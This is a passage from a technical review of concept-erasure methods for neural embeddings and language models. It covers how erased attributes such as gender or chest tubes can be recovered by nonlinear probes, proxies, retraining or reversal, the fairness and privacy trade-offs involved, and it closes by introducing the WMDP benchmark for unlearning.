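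INLP's first round then removes the direction (1, 0.5) from every activation. If g is a person's gender coordinate and t their seniority, the edit replaces t with 0.8t − 0.4g. A score that used only seniority, and was therefore fair, now depends on gender. A woman at (3, −0.5) and a man at (−1, −0.5) had the same seniority before the edit, but afterwards hers is −1.6 and his is 0. A new probe can still distinguish the outer woman from the outer man. Kumar and colleagues prove that enough further rounds can delete all the information in the activations, including what the task needs.

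Kumar and colleagues found a similar flaw in adversarial training. Several combinations of features may hold the adversary to 50% accuracy on gender. Training picks the combination with the largest margin on the task, and that combination may include gender. In experiments on four data sets, they also applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the concept. Each classifier either began to use it or became less accurate. A loss of accuracy after INLP is therefore weak evidence that a model relied on the concept. This is a further problem for the original amnesic probing experiments.

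LEACE works from the groups' means instead of a trained classifier, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. But LEACE protects only against linear predictors.

### Equal means, unequal spreads

In a hypothetical example, equal numbers of women and men have activations with a single coordinate, normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1 for women and 4 for men. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, and training it on log loss leaves its weight at zero. But values far from zero in either direction are more likely to be men's. The two curves cross at about ±1.36, so the best rule is to guess "woman" between those values and "man" outside them. This is right for 83% of women and 50% of men, or 66% overall.

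The advantage grows quickly with more coordinates. With 100 independent coordinates of this kind, the sum of their squares averages 100 for women and 400 for men, with standard deviations of about 14 and 57. A probe using this sum would almost never be wrong, but every linear probe would still have an AUROC of 0.5.

Fel and colleagues found this kind of leakage in the bird experiment. They applied LEACE to the background concept at the ninth block of DINOv2 while the whole model continued to train. At that block, the original linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a newly trained one reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The average activations for land and water backgrounds were equal, but their covariances still had different orientations. Within two layers, both linear probes could detect the background again.

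A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, can do this conversion. It outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the average output is about 0.4σ. In the example above, women's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and men's 2, so their average outputs are about 0.4 and 0.8. The unit has turned a difference in spread into a difference in means, which a linear probe can detect.

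An erased concept can also be recovered from correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 in both groups, but their correlation is 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Their sum has a standard deviation of 1.79 for women and 0.89 for men. A ReLU unit that receives the sum outputs 0.71 on average for women and 0.36 for men.

When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer instead, the nonlinear probe also failed to recover the concept. Erasure in the middle of a network is harder because later layers can use a nonlinear encoding of the concept, so preserving that encoding can reduce the training loss.

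### How training rebuilds the concept

Training can also restore a concept in linear form. Suppose past recruiters' scores equalled seniority plus gender, each coded as 1 or −1 and unrelated to the other. A screening model trained to predict these scores encodes seniority and gender in separate coordinates, and its developers delete the gender coordinate. The model's score then depends only on the seniority coordinate, so its error is the missing gender term. Further training changes any weight that reduces this error, including the encoder's weight from gender to the seniority coordinate, which starts at 0. If training changes only this weight, with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight reaches 0.1 after one step and 0.65 after ten.

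Fel and colleagues prove that this happens generally in a two-layer linear network with a fixed deletion. The old copy of the concept stays frozen, while a new one grows along the direction that the output layer already reads. The new copy grows faster when the model's errors correlate more strongly with the concept. In one simulation, the correlation between the concept and a remaining coordinate rose from 0.02 to 0.61. In the deeper networks used for language models, training pushes every block before the deletion to rebuild the concept in the same way.

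A model rebuilds an erased concept only if using the concept helps it fit the training data, as it does when the data record biased past decisions. Rebuilding also makes a second deletion more harmful than the first. In the example, gender now shares a coordinate with seniority, so deleting that coordinate removes both.

The drift of the background direction in the bird experiment fits this account, which also explains why re-estimating the direction frequently worked best. Each re-estimate stops the score from using the new copy, but it also brings back the errors that drive the regrowth.

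Repeated updates to the deletion can also harm the model, however. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small network with a nonlinear block on each side of the deletion. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the unwanted concept and 0.652 without it. When they updated the deletion every 20 steps or less often, the concept returned in a linear form, with a linear probe explaining at least 90% of its variation. Deleting it again also removed useful features, which lowered the model's accuracy to about 0.50.

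Updating the deletion every 10 steps or more often left the model using the concept almost as fully as before. A linear probe could explain less than 2% of the variation, which alone would suggest that the deletion had worked, but a nonlinear probe could explain 99%, and accuracy after a new deletion was still 0.80. Each update removes the fast-growing linear copy of the concept, but a slower-growing nonlinear copy survives.

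The nonlinear copy was roughly the product of the concept and a useful feature. In a résumé screener, this product might be positive for senior women and junior men, and negative for junior women and senior men. Its average is zero for each gender, so no linear probe can detect gender from it. A ReLU unit that receives the sum of two features a and b produces such a term, ab/max(|a|, |b|), without any special training. The copy was therefore already there after the first deletion, and repeated updates strengthened it and trained the next block to use it. When Fel and colleagues removed that block, a nonlinear probe could still read the concept well, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50.

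This was a single run of a tiny network, and it used complete deletion instead of a penalty, so it doesn't show that re-estimating the direction will cause the same problem in a large model. But a developer who updates an eraser during training should check the result with a nonlinear probe, because a linear probe would have missed this failure.

### Inferring the concept from proxies

Deleting a concept does little if other features still reveal it. The standard example is the Adult data set, drawn from the 1994 US census, in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. About 11% of women and 31% of men in the data earn that much, a ratio of 0.36. A model's disparate impact is the same ratio for its predictions, the share of women predicted to earn that much divided by the share of men. Deleting the column for sex before training leaves disparate impact almost unchanged,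 partly because another column records family relationships, and its values "husband" and "wife" reveal the sex of about 45% of the people.

Suppose a least-squares model gives men one point more than equally qualified women. If the gender column is removed, retraining replaces it with the best linear estimate of gender from the other columns. The share of the gap that survives equals the share of the variation in gender that this estimate explains. With equal numbers of men and women, a single proxy that matches gender 90% of the time explains 64% of the variation, so 0.64 points of the gap remain. With three such proxies whose errors are unrelated, 0.84 points remain.

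Language models have far more proxies available, such as the hobbies listed in the résumés Tan and colleagues used and the alumni groups in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

Proxies can also undo an edit while a language model is running. Each layer gathers information from other tokens, so a concept deleted at one token may return from unedited ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) edits the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, partly because later layers had partly undone edits at earlier layers. Wang and Lu saw related behaviour in image classifiers, where a local edit kept working for a few layers after the cue's influence had begun to spread, and then stopped. Karvonen and Marks's edit should be less vulnerable because it covers every token at every layer.

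Some proxies for an erased concept are information the user wants to keep. In Simai and colleagues' tests, predicting toxicity from a prompt's topic alone was 71.4% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. No eraser can reduce accuracy below 71.4% while fully preserving the topic.

### Erasing nonlinear information

To address the first kind of failure, researchers have built erasers that try to match the groups' whole distributions, not just their means. These methods differ in how they measure the remaining difference and in what they allow an edit to change.

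*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that projects activations onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that groups such as women and men look alike. It measures the difference between the groups by comparing pairs of activations. Two activations x and y have a similarity of exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The method adds the average similarity among women to the average among men, then subtracts twice the average between women and men. The result is zero only if the two groups' distributions are the same.

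In the example with variances of 1 and 4, and with σ = 1, the three averages are 0.577, 0.333 and 0.408. The measure is 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408, or about 0.09, so it detects a difference that the means don't show.

LEOPARD works best after LEACE has removed the linear part of a concept. On BERT's activations for the biographies, a small neural network's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 54.1% when LEOPARD kept 50 of the 768 dimensions. Always guessing the larger group would give 53.5%. Accuracy on professions also fell, from 80.0% to 54.1%. Keeping 150 dimensions gave 55.9% on gender and 65.5% on professions. A projection can only discard whole dimensions, and most of those it discards also hold useful information.

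*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, describes Obliviator, a method that uses a nonlinear edit. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which combines the squared covariances between a very large set of functions of the activation and functions of the concept. In the same example, the coordinate itself has zero covariance with being a man, but its square has a covariance of 0.75. With a suitable set of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. The paper gives an example of two variables whose correlation is only 0.03 but rises to 0.88 after suitable transformations.

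Obliviator repeats two steps. The first trains an encoder to reduce the HSIC between the representation and the concept while keeping a high HSIC with the original activations and, if available, the task labels. The second finds functions of the new representation that covary strongly with the information to be kept and not at all with the concept, and passes them to the next round. Training a single encoder to do all of this at once gave poor and unstable results.

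Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to erase a concept without producing activations that the model would never compute itself. They train a nonlinear probe and find how to change each activation to weaken the probe's prediction. They keep only the part of this change that lies along directions in which nearby unedited activations vary, and limit its size to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours. They train a new probe every eight rounds to find what the last one missed. An extended version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes up to two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

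They tested the method in 119 settings, 80 with images and 39 with text. The text settings combined 13 language models with three concepts: gender, sycophancy and safety. They also measured how much each eraser damaged a second concept it was supposed to preserve, such as profession. The table gives results for edits that lowered accuracy on the second concept by at most 3 points.

| Eraser | New nonlinear probe's accuracy above always guessing the larger group (points) | Text settings within the damage limit (of 39) | Settings within half a point of guessing |
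|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 | 7 |
| MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions | 9.8 | 30 | 11 |
| MANCE | 2.0 | 39 | 20 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 | 32 |

The restriction to natural directions appears to matter a lot. However, the figures are somewhat optimistic because Avitan and colleagues chose the best round for each eraser using the same test data they used to report the results. Their comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because all 39 of its text settings are within the limit in one table but only 13 are in another.

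Simai and colleagues use an autoencoder, which compresses an activation into a code and then reconstructs the activation from it. Their decoder also receives the concept label, here gender, so the code only has to contain the other information needed for the reconstruction. A penalty on the HSIC between the code and the label reduces the gender information in the code. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, the code retains all the other information in the activation. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of gender, which isn't true of professions.

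Simai and colleagues then tried to recover gender from the erased biographies with three kinds of probe: a neural network, a support vector machine (which can learn curved boundaries) and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar examples). The probes were 55.6%, 54.3% and 56.8% accurate, respectively, only 0.6 to 3.1 points better than the 53.7% from always guessing the larger group. Accuracy on professions stayed between 73% and 75%, far higher than with LEOPARD at a similar level of erasure.

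These methods suit shared embeddings better than a running language model. MANCE keeps the original number of coordinates, but Obliviator and the autoencoder's code generally don't, so their output can't go directly back into the model. When Simai and colleagues decoded the 512-number code and returned it to Qwen at every step, the text became unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. A larger code reduced this to 10.9. The methods also edit activations from a finished model, so they don't prevent later training from rebuilding the concept.

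### Why a failed probe is not a proof

Different probes can recover different amounts of an erased concept from the same representation. Simai and colleagues also erased race, as inferred from dialect, from BERT's activations for tweets. In one of the two tweet data sets, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, the neural network reached 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%. Using only the neural network, the more sophisticated of the two, would have missed most of the leakage.

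Different measures can also rank erasure methods differently. LEOPARD removed more gender information from the biographies than two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, as measured by probe accuracy. But both earlier methods did better when Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how much effort a probe needs to learn gender.

The amount of data matters too. Simai and colleagues tested directly whether the code depended on race by computing HSIC on new tweets and comparing it with the values they got after randomly shuffling the race labels. They ran this test on 20 separate samples, of which about one would fail by chance if the code were independent of race.

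| Tweets per sample | Samples showing dependence, mention task | Samples showing dependence, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Race was therefore still present, but too weakly to detect with 1,000 tweets. The unedited activations failed the test in every sample of every size. MANCE's text experiments used 7,200 examples for training and 2,400 for testing. At that test size, a probe's measured accuracy varies by about a point by chance, so a score equal to guessing can't rule out a small leak.

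Small leaks can matter when an attacker has several documents by the same person. If a probe classified each tweet correctly 57.3% of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be correct about 93% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a probe that misclassifies one of a person's tweets will tend to misclassify others.

An attacker who knows how the eraser works may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested MiMiC, an edit that matches the groups' means and covariances, on toxicity in Qwen. New probes identified toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy before the edit and 71.3% after it. But MiMiC's formula is reversible, and accuracy rose to 84.9% when the researchers undid the edit. MiMiC had made most of the information harder for the probes to find without removing it. LEACE can't be reversed this way because it deletes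 a dimension.

A concept could still be recoverable even if every ordinary probe failed to find it. Suppose an activation has 30 coordinates, each 1 or −1 at random, except that their product is 1 for women and −1 for men. Any 29 of them are independent of gender. A probe trained on a few thousand examples would almost certainly do no better than chance, but anyone who knew the rule could multiply the coordinates and be right every time. The four-corner pattern is the same code with two coordinates. Training is unlikely to produce the 30-coordinate version, because it would be hard for later layers to use too, but Fel and colleagues note that their analysis does not rule out codes that combine more than two features.

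Before sharing erased embeddings, a platform should test them with several kinds of probe, including ones designed for the eraser it used, and with at least as many labelled examples as an attacker could collect.

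## What erasure costs when the concept and the task are correlated

Even an eraser that works as intended can damage shared embeddings if the concept is correlated with the task. For example, a hospital might share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. It might also want to hide which patients had a chest tube (the drain from the earlier experiment), because a tube reveals past treatment. But most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so making patients with and without tubes look the same on average also hides a real difference in how often they have the condition.

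*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A collapsed lung appears in 3,196 of them, a tube in 1,423 and both in 1,253. So 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The strength of the association, β, is the difference between these shares, 0.77.

Suppose each activation had only two coordinates, one equal to 1 for a collapsed lung and the other equal to 1 for a tube, and both otherwise 0. LEACE subtracts from each coordinate its regression on the tube. The tube coordinate becomes a constant, and the diagnosis coordinate falls by 0.77 wherever there is a tube (leaving out a constant that is the same for every image):

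| Image shows | Diagnosis coordinate before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung and tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Tube only | 0 | −0.77 |

Images with and without a tube now both average 0.11, so no linear probe can detect the tubes. But a collapsed lung treated with a tube scores only slightly higher than an image with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung, so the disease is harder to detect. Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can also still tell whether there is a tube, because the score is 0.23 with one and 1 without.

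### Why the two goals conflict

The hospital could instead require equal means within each diagnosis. Images with and without a tube would then have the same average activation among patients with a collapsed lung, and likewise among everyone else. He et al. prove that a representation can't have equal means both overall and within each diagnosis if tubes and the diagnosis are associated and a linear probe can still detect the diagnosis.

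The proof uses the law of total covariance: an overall covariance equals the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the groups' averages. Let q be the share of images with a collapsed lung. For images with and without a collapsed lung respectively, let t₁ and t₀ be the shares with a tube, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean activations, and c₁ and c₀ the covariances of the activations with the tube. The overall covariance of the activations with the tube is then

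q·c₁ + (1 − q)·c₀ + q(1 − q)(t₁ − t₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Overall guardedness makes this sum zero, and guardedness within each diagnosis makes c₁ and c₀ zero. If both hold, the last term is also zero. But q(1 − q) is positive, and t₁ is larger than t₀ because tubes are more common among patients with a collapsed lung. So μ₁ must equal μ₀, and by Belrose and colleagues' theorem, no linear probe can then detect a collapsed lung.

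More thorough erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, no features of any kind can predict the outcome if they are independent of the group both overall and within each outcome.

They also show that a yes-or-no decision with a given amount of signal must have a minimum amount of unfairness. The signal is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The unfairness is the gap between the groups in how often the answer is yes, plus the larger of the gaps in their true-positive and false-positive rates. The unfairness must be at least the association β times the signal. When β is 0.77, a signal of 0.8 requires unfairness of at least 0.62. If 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants were qualified for a job, β would be 0.1, and the same signal would require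 unfairness of at least 0.08.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier predicts yes equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least β. This is because the error rate in each group is at least the difference between the share of yes predictions and the true share. For the X-rays, such a classifier would have an error rate of at least 38.5% in one of the groups. LEACE equalises only averages, so a classifier trained on its output can predict yes at different rates in the two groups and make fewer errors.

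Erasure does little harm when the concept and the task are only weakly correlated. In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, a slight dependence between the concept and the rest of the content made their nonlinear eraser only slightly worse.

Even when the concept and the task are uncorrelated, perfect erasure can leave conditional leakage, which is the information a representation gives about the concept beyond what the task label already gives. Suppose half of all patients have a collapsed lung, and half of those with a collapsed lung and half of those without one have a tube. The representation is a single number, 1 if a patient has exactly one of the two and 0 otherwise (an exclusive or, XOR). It equals 1 for half of the patients with a tube and half of those without, so on its own it gives no information about tubes. But for a patient known to have a collapsed lung, 0 means a tube and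 1 means no tube.

In this example, the number is also useless for diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that if the tube and the diagnosis are associated, every representation that is independent of the tube but still informative about the diagnosis has some conditional leakage.

### Chest X-rays after LEACE

He and colleagues measured both problems on embeddings of 768 numbers from RAD-DINO, the X-ray encoder that Fel and colleagues also used. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn. Each time, they used 80% of the remaining patients to fit LEACE and train the diagnostic probes, and the other 20% to train attackers. In practice, an attacker might be another hospital in the same project that knows which of its own patients had tubes.

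One attacker received only the embedding, and another also received the diagnosis. Each was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. For the attacker with the diagnosis, He and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each diagnosis and averaged the two, so the diagnosis alone can't raise this figure.

| Reader | AUROC before LEACE | AUROC after LEACE |
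|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for a collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 |
| Neural network for a collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 |
| Attacker without the diagnosis, detecting tubes | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, detecting tubes | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Linear attacker with the diagnosis, detecting tubes | 0.822 | 0.606 |

The linear probe's chance of ranking a random pair of images wrongly rose from 9% to 27%, while the neural network's performance barely fell. LEACE therefore mainly harmed linear probes, the only kind its guarantee covers. The attacker with the diagnosis still detected tubes far better than chance (95% interval 0.744 to 0.797).

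About 73% of the linear probe's drop in AUROC came from comparisons between images with a tube and images without. When the probe compared treated collapsed lungs with images showing neither a tube nor a collapsed lung, its AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.614. A hospital might welcome part of this drop. Before the edit, the probe detected treated collapsed lungs better than untreated ones, which suggests that it was using the tube as a shortcut. But LEACE also lowered the AUROC from 0.886 to 0.808 among images without tubes, where that shortcut can't help.

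The results for two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, were similar. The linear probe's AUROC fell by about 0.17 with each, and a neural network given the diagnosis still detected tubes with AUROCs of 0.723 and 0.731.

### Two audits that passed

Before sharing the embeddings, a hospital might train a linear probe to detect tubes and check that its AUROC is 0.5. If it uses the same data to fit LEACE, LEACE guarantees an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The check therefore doesn't measure how much a neural network, or someone who knows the diagnosis, could still learn about tubes from the embeddings.

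A more sophisticated audit compares what the attacker can infer with what the diagnosis alone reveals. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call the latter the fundamental leakage of a task, because sharing a task label also reveals whatever can be inferred from it. They prove that, if labels are uncertain, no useful representation can keep the leakage of every other attribute down to this minimum. The hospital has an easier goal because it wants to protect only one attribute.

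Someone who knows only the diagnosis would guess that patients with a collapsed lung have tubes. Given a random image with a tube and another without, this guess ranks the image with the tube higher 78% of the time and ties 20% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.886, or 0.5 + β/2. The attacker without the diagnosis reached only 0.804 after LEACE, so the embeddings appear to reveal nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis does.

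But only about 20% of those pairs have the same diagnosis, and conditional leakage concerns only these. An attacker could rank every same-diagnosis pair correctly, do no better than chance on the other pairs, and still have an overall AUROC of about 0.60. An AUROC above 0.886 would prove that the embeddings reveal more than the diagnosis, but a lower one wouldn't rule this out. To detect this kind of leakage, the auditor has to give the attacker the diagnosis and measure its performance within each diagnosis.

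Equalising the overall averages can even increase conditional leakage. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) describes a method that uses regression to predict each embedding from the patient's recorded attributes, then subtracts the prediction. In the paper's tests, the AUROC for detecting a patient's sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507. But when He and colleagues used the method to try to erase information about tubes, the AUROC for detecting tubes with a neural network that was also given the diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944.

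Suppose an embedding held only the diagnosis, 0 or 1. The method would subtract 0.77 from the embedding of every image with a recorded tube, which would add information about tubes that the diagnosis alone didn't provide. LEACE can't add information this way because it computes each edit from the activation alone.

### Predicting the loss

He and colleagues also derived a formula for the damage to linear probes. Suppose a linear score averages d higher for images with a collapsed lung, whether or not the image also shows a tube. Let m₁ be the average score for images with only a tube and m₀ the average for images with neither. The overall averages with and without a tube are then m₁ + 0.88d and m₀ + 0.11d.

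LEACE makes these equal, so m₁ = m₀ − 0.77d. A treated collapsed lung then scores m₁ + d on average, only 0.23d above the average for images with neither. In general, the separation shrinks from d to (1 − β)d.

If the scores in all four groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, a separation of d gives an AUROC of Φ(d/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the original embeddings, He and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.886 among images without tubes, which corresponds to d/(σ√2) = 1.21. (The AUROC from the diagnosis alone is also 0.886, by coincidence.) Multiplying 1.21 by 0.23 gives 0.28, which predicts an AUROC of Φ(0.28) = 0.61. The measured value was 0.614.

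The match is this close partly by luck, because two errors in the calculation partly cancelled. The calculation assumes that LEACE leaves the separation within each group unchanged, but the AUROC among images without tubes fell to 0.808. Using that value would give a prediction of about 0.58. The calculation also assumes equal means in new patients, where LEACE makes them only approximately equal. The formula predicted a total loss of 0.146 from comparing images with and without a tube, and the measured loss was 0.128.

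The formula also implies that erasure makes some comparisons easier. The separation between an untreated collapsed lung and an image with only a tube grows to 1.77d, which raises the predicted AUROC to 0.98. But less than 1% of the pairs used to test the diagnosis are of this kind, whereas 39% compare a treated collapsed lung with an image showing neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

For the job applicants with β = 0.1, the same starting AUROC of 0.886 would fall to about 0.86 for comparisons between qualified men and unqualified women, and rise to about 0.91 for comparisons between qualified women and unqualified men. This loss is separate from the drop in MMLU scores in the hiring study, which reflected damage to unrelated abilities.

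### Weaker associations in photographs of faces

To see how the cost changes with the association between task and concept, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities labelled for 40 attributes. They analysed 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to hide, and repeated the tests with four image encoders. The association ranged from 0 to 0.684, and was strongest between smiling and high cheekbones.

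The loss from comparisons between groups averaged 0.011 to 0.014 for linear probes, depending on the encoder, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations. Using only measurements made before erasure, the formula predicted this loss with an average error of about 0.003. An organisation can therefore estimate the loss for linear probes before it edits anything, but the formula greatly overestimates the loss for neural networks.

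The leakage was much larger than the damage. When He and colleagues tried to recover the erased attribute for new people without using the task label, a linear probe scored 0.54 to 0.55 and a neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. With the task label, LEACE left 92% to 97% of the original conditional leakage.

Correlation explains little of this. Most of the attributes were only weakly associated with the task, and giving the attacker the task label changed its performance by only about 0.003 on average. Most of the leakage was nonlinear, so an ordinary audit with a neural network would have found it, but the same audit of the X-rays would have seemed reassuring.

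### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE, the method He and colleagues propose, removes the covariance with the tube within each diagnosis (c₁ and c₀) and leaves the part that comes from the diagnosis. In the two-coordinate example, the diagnosis coordinate stays at 0 or 1. The tube coordinate becomes the share of patients in each group who have tubes, 0.39 for every patient with a collapsed lung and 0.01 for everyone else, so it carries no information beyond the diagnosis.

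The hospital needs labels for both tubes and diagnoses to fit the map, but then applies the same map to every image without using labels. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest earlier method, which also equalises means within each task label but does so while training the encoder. The version from He and colleagues works on finished embeddings.

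On the X-rays, it reduced the linear probe's AUROC loss from 0.176 to 0.042, leaving an AUROC of 0.865. Among images without tubes, the AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.808 after ordinary LEACE, so the improvement doesn't come only from keeping the tube as a shortcut. The attacker with the diagnosis did about as well as before, at 0.767 compared with 0.771.

With the new method, tubes remain easier to infer from the embedding alone. The attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.857, compared with 0.804 after ordinary LEACE. An auditor who used only this attacker would wrongly conclude that the new method leaks more about tubes beyond what the diagnosis reveals. This matters little to a hospital that shares the diagnoses anyway, since recipients could already infer tubes from them. A hospital that wants to keep the diagnoses secret should not share embeddings designed to reveal them.

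The method still protects only against linear attackers, and only approximately on new patients. Only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, and each fit used about 100 of them to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker did slightly better after the new method (AUROC 0.651) than after ordinary LEACE (0.608). When He and colleagues fitted both erasers to the embeddings being released, the AUROC was 0.502 for the new method and 0.564 for LEACE, so LEACE leaves some leakage even without estimation error.

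The advantage also depends on a strong association between the concept and the task. Among the most strongly associated third of CelebA pairs, task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons between groups. Among the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

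Preserving everything the task label reveals about gender is harder to justify for a résumé screener. If the label is a past recruiter's decision and the recruiter favoured men, task-conditional LEACE preserves the association between gender and being hired. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Ordinary LEACE is closer to achieving equal selection rates, and task-conditional LEACE is closer to achieving equal error rates.

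### Preserving the task's covariance

Another approach keeps overall guardedness and tries to preserve task information directly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, which removes the activations' covariance with the concept while leaving their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the linear edits that do both, it changes the activations least.

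Preserving the task covariance can't avoid the conflict. It keeps μ₁ and μ₀ apart, so the last term in the equation for the overall covariance isn't zero. Since the terms sum to zero, c₁ or c₀ must be nonzero to cancel the last one. Tubes therefore remain linearly detectable within at least one diagnosis.

SPLINCE also doesn't help a linear probe retrained on the edited activations without a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that such a probe makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Both edits delete the same direction, so their outputs differ only by an invertible linear map, and retraining can adjust the weights to compensate. In the two-coordinate example, SPLINCE stretches LEACE's diagnosis coordinate by a factor of about 1.4, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The distance between a treated collapsed lung and a chest with neither a collapsed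 lung nor treatment is still only 23% of the distance for an untreated collapsed lung. In He and colleagues' tests, the results for retrained linear readers differed by at most 0.009 between the two edits.

The stretching helps if training penalises large weights, because a stronger signal needs smaller weights. After erasing gender, Holstege and colleagues retrained classifiers with such a penalty to recognise professors from short biographies. The more strongly gender and profession were correlated in the training data, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the group classified least accurately.

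It can also help when nobody retrains the later layers, as in most language models. Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions, such as plumbers being men, while keeping facts, such as waitresses being women. They scored professions on both stereotypical and factual gender, and measured how a one-point rise in each score changed a model's odds of writing "he" instead of "she".

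In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in the stereotype score multiplied these odds by 3.98 before any edit, and by slightly less than 1 after either LEACE or SPLINCE. For the factual score, the multiplier was 19.0 before the edit, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. But in Llama 2 13B, SPLINCE raised the factual multiplier from 20.2 to 33.2, so the model's behaviour can change even when the covariance is preserved. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

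### How much perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if an edited representation reveals nothing about a concept A, it can keep at most H(X|A) bits of information about the original representation X. H(X|A) is the average number of bits needed to identify X when A is already known. This limit applies to every eraser, linear or not.

Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two that occur only for women and two only for men. Identifying one takes two bits, and gender supplies one of them, so an eraser can keep at most one bit. It can reach this limit by merging each of the women's representations with one of the men's. If the women's two were equally common but men had one of theirs 90% of the time and the other 10%, this merging would leave evidence of gender. An eraser could remove gender completely by assigning some representations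 at random, but it would keep less than the limit. The proofs assume a finite number of representations, none of which occurs in more than one group.

A yes-or-no concept carries at most one bit, which is little compared with what an embedding of 768 numbers can hold, but the limit can still matter because the task may need the lost information. By the same reasoning, if a representation reveals nothing about tubes, the information it holds about the diagnosis can't exceed the uncertainty that remains once we know whether there is a tube. In the Dunedin data, the diagnosis carries 0.65 bits per image on average, of which 0.50 remain unknown once we know whether there is a tube. Perfect erasure would therefore lose at least 23% of the information about the diagnosis, however well it preserved everything else.

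In the same paper's tests on synthetic data, existing methods fell short of the limit. LEACE and INLP kept much of the original information but also left a lot of information about the concept. The nonlinear methods FaRM and KRaM removed the concept but lost much of the other information. The paper's own eraser reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched apart from relabelling. But it needs an estimate of each group's whole distribution, which is hard to get for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

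## Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from generative models

LEACE can erase gender from embeddings because every résumé used to fit it has a gender label. Knowledge of how to make a weapon can't be labeled this way because it consists of thousands of facts and procedures, most of which also belong to ordinary biology, chemistry or medicine. A fact may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with others.

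The facts a model can recall are stored in its weights, while its activations for a prompt reflect what the prompt brings up. Deleting the activation direction that separates text about viruses from other text might make a model worse at detecting the topic, but it wouldn't delete what the model has learned about viruses. To remove knowledge, developers either change a trained model's weights, which they call unlearning, or leave the knowledge out of the training data.

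### Testing for missing knowledge

Many of these studies use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about subjects close to weapons work but harmless in themselves. Each question has four choices, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%.

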